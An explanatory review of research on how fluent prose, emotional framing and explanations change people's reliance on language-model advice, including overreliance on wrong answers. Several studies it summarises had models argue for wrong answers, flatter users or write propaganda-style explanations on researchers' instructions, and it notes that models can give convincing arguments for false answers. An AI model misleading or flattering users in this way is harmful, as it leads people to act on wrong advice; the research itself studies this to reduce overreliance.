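# How emotional framing and fluent wording affect reliance on advice from language models

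## Advice, trust and reliance: what is measured and what is varied

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them whether to see a doctor about a rash, how to answer a landlord or which loan to take. Two answers can recommend the same thing for the same reasons but read differently. One may be terse and dry, while the other is written in smooth paragraphs or includes a story about someone who ignored the advice and suffered for it. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study whether such differences change how readily people follow advice, and whether they make people more likely to follow advice that is wrong.

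Overreliance means following advice that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) review the research on it and give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. They suspect that style contributes to such errors, since current models tend to produce confident, fluent text whether or not the content is correct, and readers may mistake fluency for reliability. This is still largely a hypothesis. They concede that evidence of overreliance on language models is thin, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures.

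### Deciding before and after the advice

Most experiments use a procedure from older research on advice between people, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The judge, who makes the final decision, first answers a question alone. The judge then sees a recommendation from the advisor, here a language model or some other program, and answers again, either keeping or changing the first answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, chose between two predictions about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

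Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that 20 of them had people decide both before and after seeing it. The first decision records what the person would have done without help, and the influence of advice is hard to measure without it. However, deciding first can also reduce overreliance, and earlier researchers had used it successfully for that purpose, according to *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). Few people write down their own answer before they open a chatbot, so these experiments may well find less overreliance than there is in daily life.

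### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. It is easy to compute but overstates reliance, because it includes cases where the person would have chosen the same answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this by including only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the advised answer.

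He and colleagues computed both measures for 249 people who solved logic problems with an AI's help. Agreement was 66.5% and the switch fraction was 45.3%. If nobody abandoned an answer that the advice had confirmed, the first answer already matched the advice in about 39% of cases, since 39% plus 45.3% of the remaining 61% is roughly 66.5%. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over participants. More than half of the agreement would therefore have existed before anyone saw the advice. The assumption is reasonable, because in a pre-study with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), no student changed an answer that matched the advice. The main experiment then showed advice only where it disagreed with the participant's answer.

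For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that repainting her flat will cost 800 euros. A chatbot estimates 1,200, and she settles on 900. She has moved 100 of the 400 euros between her first guess and the advice, so the weight of the advice is 100/400, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway towards it, and 1 that she adopted it fully. Values outside that range also occur. If she had lowered her estimate to 700 after reading the advice, the weight would be −0.25.

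The ratio becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If her first guess had been 1,190 and her last 1,210, the weight would be 2, for a change of 20 euros that may have had nothing to do with the chatbot. Researchers therefore drop cases with small gaps or cut off extreme values. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, reports average weights of 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, after both kinds of trimming. A different calculation, which gives more influence to rounds with large gaps, reverses the order of the two AIs, with 0.65 for the company's and 0.55 for the personal one, although the margins of error on this second pair overlap. Weights of advice from different experiments are thus hard to compare unless the researchers computed them in the same way.

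### Why trust is a poor stand-in for reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the model is competent or means well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Persuasion is a change in what somebody believes. Reliance is the act of following advice when making a decision. Each can occur without the others. A driver who has little trust in her satnav may still follow its directions because she is late, and a man may be fully persuaded by a chatbot's case for changing banks but never change.

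Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured all three in one experiment. 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, it always contradicted the student's first answer.

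The students in that group had noticed the assistant's mistakes. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for an assistant that had been right every time. Yet in the fifth conversation 61% of them adopted its answer. Jones and colleagues call this outcome "persuader success", but it measures reliance. Their other measure, the shift in the student's confidence towards the assistant's answer, captures persuasion in the narrower sense. The shift averaged 19 points on a scale from −100 to 100 and fell just short of statistical significance.

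Two details of the design make the 61% less striking. Each student had been very unsure about the last question, so the researchers estimate that about 40% would have changed sides by chance. The assistant was also right about half the time on that question, whatever its earlier record, so some students were right to follow it. The result still shows that students can often rely on an assistant they trust little. In the fourth conversation, on a question where they had felt sure of their answer, only 35% switched to the same assistant's answer when it disagreed with them. How sure people are of their own answer seems to matter at least as much as what they think of the advisor.

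In other studies, trust and reliance are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire scores and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Students who thought aloud and gave interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, apparently because experts are socially harder to approach. This evidence comes from the students' own accounts, so it is weaker than observed behaviour. Still, an experiment that finds a friendly or polished answer raises trust does not show whether people will act on that answer.

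### Why the advice must sometimes be wrong

To measure overreliance, experimenters have to include some incorrect advice and record separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. The difference between these two rates, called discrimination, is how much more often people follow correct advice. Suppose that a moving story raises the share of people who follow a piece of advice from 60% to 75% in an experiment where all the advice is correct. This would not establish that the story helps, because it might raise the share just as much for incorrect advice, which the experiment did not include.

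People can rely heavily on advice without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Across all groups in an experiment by Jones and colleagues, students adopted the assistant's final answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference well within chance. In a later experiment by the same researchers, with GPT-5 as the advisor, people who had been confident of their first answers adopted the advisor's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong.

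Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people follow right advice or reject wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, this share can rise just because people follow all advice more often, even if they get no better at telling right from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the explanations affected people's readiness to follow the advice about equally whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

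Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis show that the traditional scheme counts it as overreliance when a person starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice that matches it, and keeps the answer, even though the advice changed nothing. A stricter scheme, which ten of their 22 studies use, includes only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right at first. It measures how often people with a wrong answer switched to right advice, and how often people with a right answer kept it despite wrong advice.

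All these measures suit a single question with one correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues object that conversations with language models seldom take this form, because advice accumulates over many turns, an answer can be partly right, and a question about a marriage or a career may have no correct answer. For fluent and persuasive output in particular, they propose controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers compare how often people rely on the model with how often it is correct.

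Records of real conversations do not show whether users relied on the advice. Biswas and Lin (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026) examined 489,283 model answers together with the user's next message. When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The rest carried on, which Biswas and Lin label "accepting". But some of those users may have disbelieved the answer or looked it up elsewhere, and the records end before any decision.

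### One piece of advice in four versions

An example makes it easier to see what experimenters vary. Someone asks a chatbot whether to install a system update right away, and the chatbot recommends making a backup first.

| | Neutral | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | Back up laptop before update. Updates sometimes fail. Failed update can wipe disk. One user lost two years of her tax records. Backup takes 20 minutes. | Back up laptop before update. Updates sometimes fail. Failed update can wipe disk. One user lost every photo of her dead son. Backup takes 20 minutes. |
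| Fluent | Back up your laptop before you install the update, because updates sometimes fail and a failed one can wipe the disk. That is how one user lost two years of her tax records, whereas a backup takes 20 minutes. | Back up your laptop before you install the update, because updates sometimes fail and a failed one can wipe the disk. That is how one user lost every photo of her dead son, whereas a backup takes 20 minutes. |

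The two columns differ only in emotional content, the part of the text that arouses feeling. Both mention a user who lost something. If only the emotional versions mentioned her, they would contain an extra piece of evidence, and we couldn't tell whether readers responded to the grief or to the example. The match is still imperfect, because it is hard to add feeling to a text without also adding a reason to follow the advice. Photographs of a dead child can't be replaced, while tax records often can, so even an unmoved reader might find the emotional version a better argument for a backup.

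Warm tone is friendly or caring wording directed at the user, whatever the content. Adding "I know updates are a nuisance, and I'd hate for you to lose anything" would make the tax-record version warm without giving it a sad story, while the terse version with the photographs is cold despite its emotional content. Emotional framing covers both emotional content and warm tone. A researcher who adds a sad story and caring wording together cannot tell which of them affected the reader.

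The rows differ in wording. Fluent wording is polished, connected prose, and terse wording makes the same points in clipped form. In the fluent version, "because" marks the second point as the reason for the first, while readers of the terse version have to infer this. Fluent wording also tends to change other things, most obviously length. The fluent versions above have 39 words and the terse ones 26, which makes the fluent text 50% longer. The difference in length can be far greater in real experiments. When Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors, people adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%, but the model's messages were also about four times as long.

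Confidence is another separate variable. The cautious claim "updates sometimes fail" and the bold claim "updates will fail" can each be written in smooth or clipped prose. Careless shortening removes the cautious words first. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that readers tend to take a plain statement without hedges as confident, so a terse version that has lost its "sometimes" may seem more confident than the fluent one. All four versions above therefore keep both "sometimes" and "can".

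Processing fluency is the ease a reader feels in taking in a text. Good prose usually increases it, as do a clear typeface and a familiar subject, but a technician glancing at a phone may find a terse version easier to read. Rewriting a text probably changes its processing fluency, but an experimenter has to ask readers how easy they found the text to confirm this.

### Two routes to persuasion

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) gives the most widely known explanation of why wording or feeling can matter when the reasons stay the same. In this model, elaboration means the thinking that a person does about a message. People who are motivated and able to think it through take the central route, weighing the arguments and being convinced only by strong ones. People who are tired, hurried or indifferent take the peripheral route and go by surface cues,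 such as the speaker's apparent expertise or likeability.

Fluent wording could affect reliance by either route. As a cue, it makes the source seem competent, which should raise reliance on right and wrong advice alike. But it may also help readers follow the argument, which should make them better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Emotional content could work either way too, since a sad story can replace thought or prompt it. Measuring how well readers tell right advice from wrong helps to separate these possibilities, provided that the wrong advice comes with visibly weaker arguments. Language models can often give good-sounding arguments for false answers, and careful reading then protects readers less than the theory would suggest.

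Jones and colleagues used the model to predict that an assistant with a bad record would make people wary and lead them to weigh each claim, so that telling the truth would help it more than it would help an assistant with a good record. They found no sign of this in the answers people chose, and the difference in confidence ratings was in the opposite direction. Across their experiments, however, people with a high need for cognition (a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) resisted the advisor best, and flattery was the tactic most often associated with success. Both findings are correlations, but they fit the two routes rather well.

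## Fluent wording as a sign of truth

Long before chatbots, psychologists noticed that people are somewhat more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to take in, even if the ease is unrelated to its truth. Schwarz et al. (2020) review this research, which also covers judgements of trust, risk, popularity and beauty. If this also applies to advice, a chatbot's fluent prose could make people more likely to believe wrong answers. However, the original experiments mostly used single sentences of trivia, and newer experiments with longer texts from language models either changed other things along with the wording or did not vary the wording.

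### How ease becomes belief

Suppose a woman reads that the city of Osorno is in Chile and does not know whether this is correct. The sentence is short and the print is clear, so she reads it easily. She does not notice where this ease comes from, because clear print, simple grammar and a fact she has met before all feel much the same. She may therefore mistake the ease for familiarity and think she has heard of Osorno before, or just feel that the statement sounds right.

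Treating easily understood claims as true often works, because claims that people have come across many times are easy to understand and are probably true more often than claims picked at random. Ease misleads people when it comes from something unrelated to truth, such as the typeface or skilled editing.

If this explanation is correct, ease should matter most when people have little other information. There is some evidence that people consult their own knowledge first and rely on ease only when they know too little, though researchers still dispute the order. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they may be especially open to the effect. Ease should matter less once people notice its source. If they realise that a paragraph is easy to read because a program tidied it, they have no reason to believe it more.

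Schwarz et al. distinguish perceptual fluency, the ease of seeing the words, from the ease of working out what they mean. A chatbot shows terse and polished answers in the same typeface, so polish can only make an answer easier to understand, not easier to see. The best-known fluency experiments varied legibility or repetition rather than wording, so their results apply to wording only by analogy.

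### Legibility, repetition and long words

Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested the effect of legibility in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, either in blue or red, which were easy to read, or in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder ones about as often as chance.

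The effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.13). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the individual values are. If both sets of judgements followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen judgement of a clear statement would be higher than one of a faint statement about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if colour made no difference.

Repetition has a larger effect. In a typical experiment, people rate the truth of trivia statements and later rate a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 such studies, Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke found that ratings of the same statement rose between the first and second encounter (d = 0.39), and that repeated statements were rated higher than new ones (d = 0.50). These figures may be too high if journals are more willing to publish studies that find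 an effect. Partly because of this concern, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) carried out a new meta-analysis of 182 studies with 31,184 participants, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*.

The effect of repetition is a poor estimate of the effect of polished wording. A reader who has seen a claim before may remember it, or may reasonably suppose that several people believe it, but has neither reason to trust a claim just because it is well worded. Legibility seems a closer comparison because changing it alters neither the content of a claim nor the reader's history with it. Its effect is only about a quarter to a third as large as that of repetition.

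The effect may also depend on contrast. In 2009 Dechêne and colleagues found that repeated statements seemed truer only when people saw them mixed with new ones. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* suggests this may be because a statement seems true when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several hard ones. Someone who gets equally smooth answers from a chatbot every day would rarely experience this contrast. An experiment that shows each person both clumsy and polished answers could therefore find a larger effect than occurs in everyday use.

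Oppenheimer (2006) reports in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* that most undergraduates admitted to choosing complicated words to seem intelligent. In three experiments he varied the complexity of texts and found that readers judged the writers of more complex texts to be less intelligent. In one comparison he used a thesaurus to replace simple words with ornate ones and had 71 students rate the results, according to Neatorama's *The consequence of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity* (2009), a popular account of the work.

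This suggests that readers draw conclusions about an author from how hard a text is to read. But Oppenheimer's readers judged intelligence, and a reader can find an author pompous and still follow the advice. Needlessly long words are also bad style, so his result fits the idea that readers think better of authors who write well. It doesn't support the idea that impressive prose has the same effect.

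### Why polish used to be informative

Readers could have good reason to trust well-written texts more. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, explain this with costly signalling, an idea from economics and biology. A signal is informative when it is too hard or expensive to produce for those who lack the quality it stands for. Articulate prose used to take education and editing, so people who wrote well tended either to know their subject or to be able to pay someone to check the text.

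Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of reliable authors and 20% of unreliable ones write polished prose. A reader who at first thinks an author equally likely to be reliable or unreliable should, on seeing polished prose, raise the probability of reliability to 80%, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If a language model then lets every author produce polished prose without effort, the probability stays at 50%, because 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Economists call the first situation a separating equilibrium, because reliable and unreliable authors behave differently, and the second a pooling equilibrium, because they behave alike.

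Zhang and colleagues argue that readers treat polished writing as if it still took effort to produce, which they call the "Fluency Trap". The argument is strongest when readers don't know whether a person or a program wrote the text, as with an article or an email. Chatbot users already know that a program wrote the answer, but the model writes right and wrong answers equally well, so polish doesn't help users tell them apart. It may still be sensible to trust a model because of its record of being right, rather than because of its prose.

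People can unlearn the link between fluency and truth, at least in experiments. In *The differential effects of fluency* (2016), participants learned to associate high fluency with false statements, which reversed the usual effect. This was harder to learn when the fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. However, the experiments were set up to teach this association, whereas a chatbot user who acts on poor advice about a pension may not discover the mistake for twenty years.

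Feedback also helps people recognise text written by a model, which they would need to do before discounting its fluent wording. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants began with wrong ideas about how rigid and how readable the model's text would be. Those who were told after each pair whether they had been right became more accurate, while the others made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

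### True and invented texts in equally good prose

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument on 81 people recruited online, none of whom claimed expert knowledge of the topics. The participants read short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing and rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and the researchers invented others, with details such as a "Hua Dynasty" in China, and matched them to the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. Each participant saw one text with no additional information, one with a "Made with AI" label and one with a provenance display, a sidebar that showed how many of the text's claims had verified sources.

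Without a label or display, the false texts scored 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 43% of the time if readers rated the two kinds of text the same (p = .43). Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm the Fluency Trap. Some participants' comments support this interpretation; one said they had judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

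The non-significant difference leaves open whether readers could distinguish the texts to some degree. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a 1.7-point advantage for the false texts to a 0.7-point advantage for the true ones. Readers may therefore have had a modest ability to recognise the truth, or a clear preference for the false texts, but a large ability to recognise the truth is unlikely. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in total, and found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by a d of 1.12. On the scale used here, that would be a gap of about 2.7 points, far outside the interval.

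But the interval accounts only for chance, and the true and false texts also differed in topic and readers, because each group of participants read a different combination of topics and displays. Without a display, the false texts were about silk or matcha, while the true one was always about quantum computing. If readers find quantum computing hard to believe, they would rate the true text lower regardless of how well they could judge its accuracy. The results with the "Made with AI" label fit this explanation. There the quantum computing text was false and again scored lower, at 5.04, compared with 6.70 for the true texts about silk and matcha.

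The experiment also had no badly written texts, so it can't show that fluency caused anybody's belief. Readers who knew nothing about the history of silk couldn't have told the true texts from the invented ones even if they had ignored style. The average ratings in the experiment were close to the middle of the scale, which looks more like uncertainty than strong trust. A test of the Fluency Trap would need clumsy versions of the same true and false texts. If the trap exists, readers should believe the false text more when it is polished than when it is clumsy.

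The provenance display produced a much larger gap, with ratings of 3.93 for false texts and 8.08 for true ones. In this part of the experiment, the researchers set the display by hand so that it was always correct. Their automatic version did far worse in a separate test on 200 model answers, 41 of which contained fabrications. Its score separated good answers from bad ones barely better than chance (0.535, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The readers' ratings show that people will follow a clear signal of evidence over the impression the prose made, and they would presumably do so even when the signal is wrong.

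### What a hundred rewrites do to a text

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, compared texts that differed in wording and in other ways. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to pass on the important parts to another AI agent. They fed the output back to the same model with the same instruction, repeated this 100 times, and then asked for a version for a human reader. In each of their reading experiments, about 200 people read either original or rewritten texts.

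In the experiment closest to advice, participants read two short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, one full of hedges and the other extremely assertive. They gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Hedged text, original | Hedged text, rewritten | Assertive text, original | Assertive text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trust | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
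| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Would share | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Readers found both texts more credible and trusted them more after rewriting. They were also more willing to share them, but no more willing to use sweeteners. For the hedged text, willingness to use them fell by 0.40 points, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that rewriting by a model may make a text sound more authoritative without making it equally persuasive about concrete decisions.

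The gap may have other causes. People's use of sweeteners depends on taste, habit and whether they want to lose weight, and one short paragraph may be too little to change it. A text can also become more credible by claiming less, which gives readers less reason to act. Participants made no actual choices in the experiment and only reported their intentions to share and to use sweeteners. Still, the pattern recurs with two other texts. Rewriting a news story about library renovations had no significant effect on support for the project, and rewriting a debate about a controversial campus speaker had no significant effect on support for hosting the speaker.

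The increase in credibility cannot be attributed to polish alone. The originals came from a set that Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote to range from extreme caution ("remains speculative") to extreme certainty ("mathematical fact"), and almost any editor would have made the texts at either end sound more reasonable. Over the 100 rewrites, texts from across the set converged on a moderate level of confidence. Readers also rated the confidence of the rewritten texts as more appropriate, by 1.02 points for the hedged text and 0.76 for the assertive one. This change in confidence could account for much of the added trust. The reported ratings do not cover how easy the texts were to read.

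Readers noticed the losses in other kinds of text. The library story shrank from 195 words to around 50, and people who read the short version rated it less informative and answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original. When the model rewrote personal posts about a career change, it also muted their emotional content, and readers found them much less genuine. The rating for the more emotional of the two posts fell from 6.02 to 4.74. A smooth, neutral style seems to suit a text about sweeteners better than a personal post.

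### Legal advice that was harder to read

If readers prefer text from language models because it is easy to read, they should prefer it less when it is hard to read. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, found a case where this prediction seems to fail. They collected 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, such as whether a landlord could evict a tenant for keeping a dog. Lawyers and ChatGPT-4o each answered every question in a paragraph. Participants read nine answers of each kind and rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

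When 50 people did this without knowing who had written each answer, they gave the model's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. The differences are small but statistically reliable. Yet the model's answers were harder to read, averaging 72 on the Lix readability index against 57 for the lawyers'. Lix adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with more than six letters, and a score of about 60 or more counts as very difficult.

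Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, which would be the opposite of what Oppenheimer found, but they did not test this. Perhaps readers expect legal advice to contain long words and find it more professional when it does. The model's answers may also have been easier to follow despite their high Lix score, because Lix does not measure how well one sentence leads to the next. The researchers did not ask participants how easy the texts felt to read. The experiments therefore refute the idea that people preferred the model for its short words and sentences, but they do not show whether processing fluency played a part.

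Differences other than readability could explain the preference. Schneiders and colleagues note that lawyers tend to hedge and present both sides, while language models often sound certain. A simpler possibility is that people find it easier to feel confident acting on advice that names an action. In the answers to the tenant with the dog, the model recommended negotiation and then help from a housing charity, whereas the lawyer discussed whether a spoken promise can change a written lease and did not say what to do next. The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so readers can't have preferred the model's just for looking more thorough.

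The preference disappeared when people knew the source. Another 50 participants, who saw a label on every answer, rated the model's answers 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the change came from higher ratings for the lawyers. Chatbot users know the source, so the model's advantage with unlabelled answers may not carry over to them. A separate group of 110 people guessed who had written the texts and did somewhat better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to have come from a lawyer about 59% of the time.

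Nobody checked whether the legal advice was correct, so the experiments can show a preference but not overreliance. The results also reflect how one model wrote in 2024 and how three lawyers wrote when asked for a single paragraph, a form lawyers rarely use. Newer models may well write differently.

A cleaner test would keep the reasoning fixed and change only the prose. Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), in *Eclipsing Expertise*, propose giving different groups of experts more or less eloquent versions of the same AI analysis. Every version contains the same logical error, and the experiment would test whether experts miss it more often when the writing is better. Their abstract describes the design but reports no results. The experiment would measure overreliance directly, which none of the experiments with rewritten or legal texts did. If it also included an error-free analysis in both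 styles, it could measure how well experts distinguish sound analyses from flawed ones.

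## Bare answers against full explanations

When people ask a chatbot a yes-or-no question, it usually adds a paragraph on why the answer is right. Removing that paragraph changes more than rewording it would, because the reader loses the reasons. A bare answer, which gives only the verdict, therefore differs from a terse one, which keeps every point in fewer words.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without explanations. One of their questions was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The bare answer was a 12-word sentence saying no, while the explained answer had 93 words. Two of the added sentences gave the figures (213 million people in Brazil and about 440 million on the continent, so roughly 48%), and the other two mostly repeated the conclusion. Someone who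 trusts the longer answer more could be responding to the figures, to the smooth prose, or just to the presence of an explanation. Experiments have shown fairly clearly that explanations raise reliance, but there is less evidence about which of these causes the increase.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. Every question came with an answer from "Theta", supposedly a prototype AI system. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT. Half of the answers were right, half had an explanation, and half had three links to sources, and each participant saw every combination of these once. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

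The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's, with discrimination in the last column.

| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Many participants would therefore have given the wrong answer anyway. The researchers also did not ask participants for their own answer before showing Theta's, so the agreement rates overstate reliance. Comparisons between the rows are still fair because they randomly assigned the types of response to the questions.

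Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with Theta by about 9 percentage points when it was right and about 7 when it was wrong. They widened the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones by 6.4 points without sources, but narrowed it by 2.2 points with them. The researchers report no reliable difference between the effect on right answers and the effect on wrong ones, so the explanations seem to have moved people towards Theta's answer whether or not it was right.

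People also could not tell good explanations from bad ones. Among answers without sources, they rated Theta's justification 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a bare wrong answer, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it included an explanation. In a real conversation, some of those questions might have exposed the mistake.

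Whether this leaves people worse off depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right half the time, and explanations raised the share of correct final answers by about one percentage point. If the effects stayed the same with a model that was right nine times out of ten, the gain would be about seven points, because people would have far more right answers to follow. Explanations would still increase overreliance on the wrong answers. But the effects may well change with a more accurate model, and Kim and colleagues name this as a question for further research.

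### Neutral explanations and propaganda

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied whether participants saw an explanation and what style it was written in. They recruited 320 people online. Half read a table of facts about a person from US census data and decided whether that person earned more than about $108,000 a year in today's money. The other half decided whether a student would pass a class. Each participant made 20 decisions with predictions from GPT-4o, and learned after each decision whether it had been correct. The model was right about three-quarters of the time on income and two-thirds on school results.

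In each task, a quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a narrative explanation, a prose account of why the model gave its answer, in one of three styles. The researchers asked GPT-4o only to explain its prediction for the neutral version, to use a persuasive style for the second, and to use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the extreme version. One neutral explanation cited a woman's managerial job, degree and investment income. The extreme version of the same case described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

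Explanations affected how often people followed the prediction (p = .03). People who saw neutral explanations followed it more often than those who saw the prediction alone (p = .03). The reported test statistic implies a Cohen's d of about 0.45, or about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would follow the AI more often than one from the prediction-only group. The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect, which was not quite significant. Reliance fell back in the extreme group, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that it would keep rising with persuasiveness. They suggest that participants may not have found the extreme explanations convincing.

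The neutral explanations added few or no facts. They mostly interpreted details that all participants could already see, for instance by treating a lack of failed classes as a sign of steady work. New evidence therefore probably does not explain the extra reliance, although the explanations may have helped some people who did not know how to interpret the table.

Waiting could also have affected participants' answers. The explanations appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until the last word had appeared. At the average speed, a 150-word explanation took about nine seconds, while people with a bare prediction could answer immediately. The delay may have given some people time to abandon their first impression. A control group that waited just as long without reading anything would have shown whether the delay mattered.

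### Where the extra reliance fell

People relied more on the AI when it explained itself, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate (p = .44). The experiment could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy, so this result does not show that the extra reliance fell on wrong predictions. Suppose that the AI is right 70% of the time, and that explanations raise reliance by five percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike. People then gain 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points of accuracy by following more right predictions and lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points by following more wrong ones, a net gain of two points. With 80 people per condition making 20 decisions each, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about three points, which is larger than that gain. For accuracy to stay the same, reliance would have to rise more than twice as much on wrong predictions as on right ones.

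Marusich and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong predictions separately. They had not planned this analysis, so it can suggest an explanation but not confirm it. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which shows that they had some ability to spot mistakes. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. The researchers give no significance test for this pattern, and each participant saw only about six wrong predictions, so the rates are imprecise.

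Two other exploratory results count against the persuasive styles. About 23% of people who saw persuasive or extreme explanations were more accurate than the AI itself, compared with about 31% of those who saw neutral explanations or none, but this difference could be due to chance. People in the extreme group also took much longer to decide, even though the clock started only when the full text was on the screen. Perhaps they were rereading the text or were puzzled by its style.

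Kim and colleagues used a very different task from Marusich and colleagues, but in both studies explanations raised reliance on right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' explanations often gave people new facts, while those of Marusich and colleagues mostly interpreted facts people already had. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations also affected reliance on right and wrong advice about equally. These results make it fairly likely that explanations raise reliance without making people much better at spotting errors, at least when readers know little about the question.

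### Length, polish or reasons

Kim and colleagues cite psychology research showing that people favour longer, more detailed explanations. In their preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions, and one said that the more it explained, the more they could rely on it. Such preferences may also have shaped the models, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers.

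Readers also seem to take an explanation as a sign of accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Marusich and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of answers that come with explanations. This finding is about confidence rather than decisions, but it fits the higher agreement that Kim and colleagues observed.

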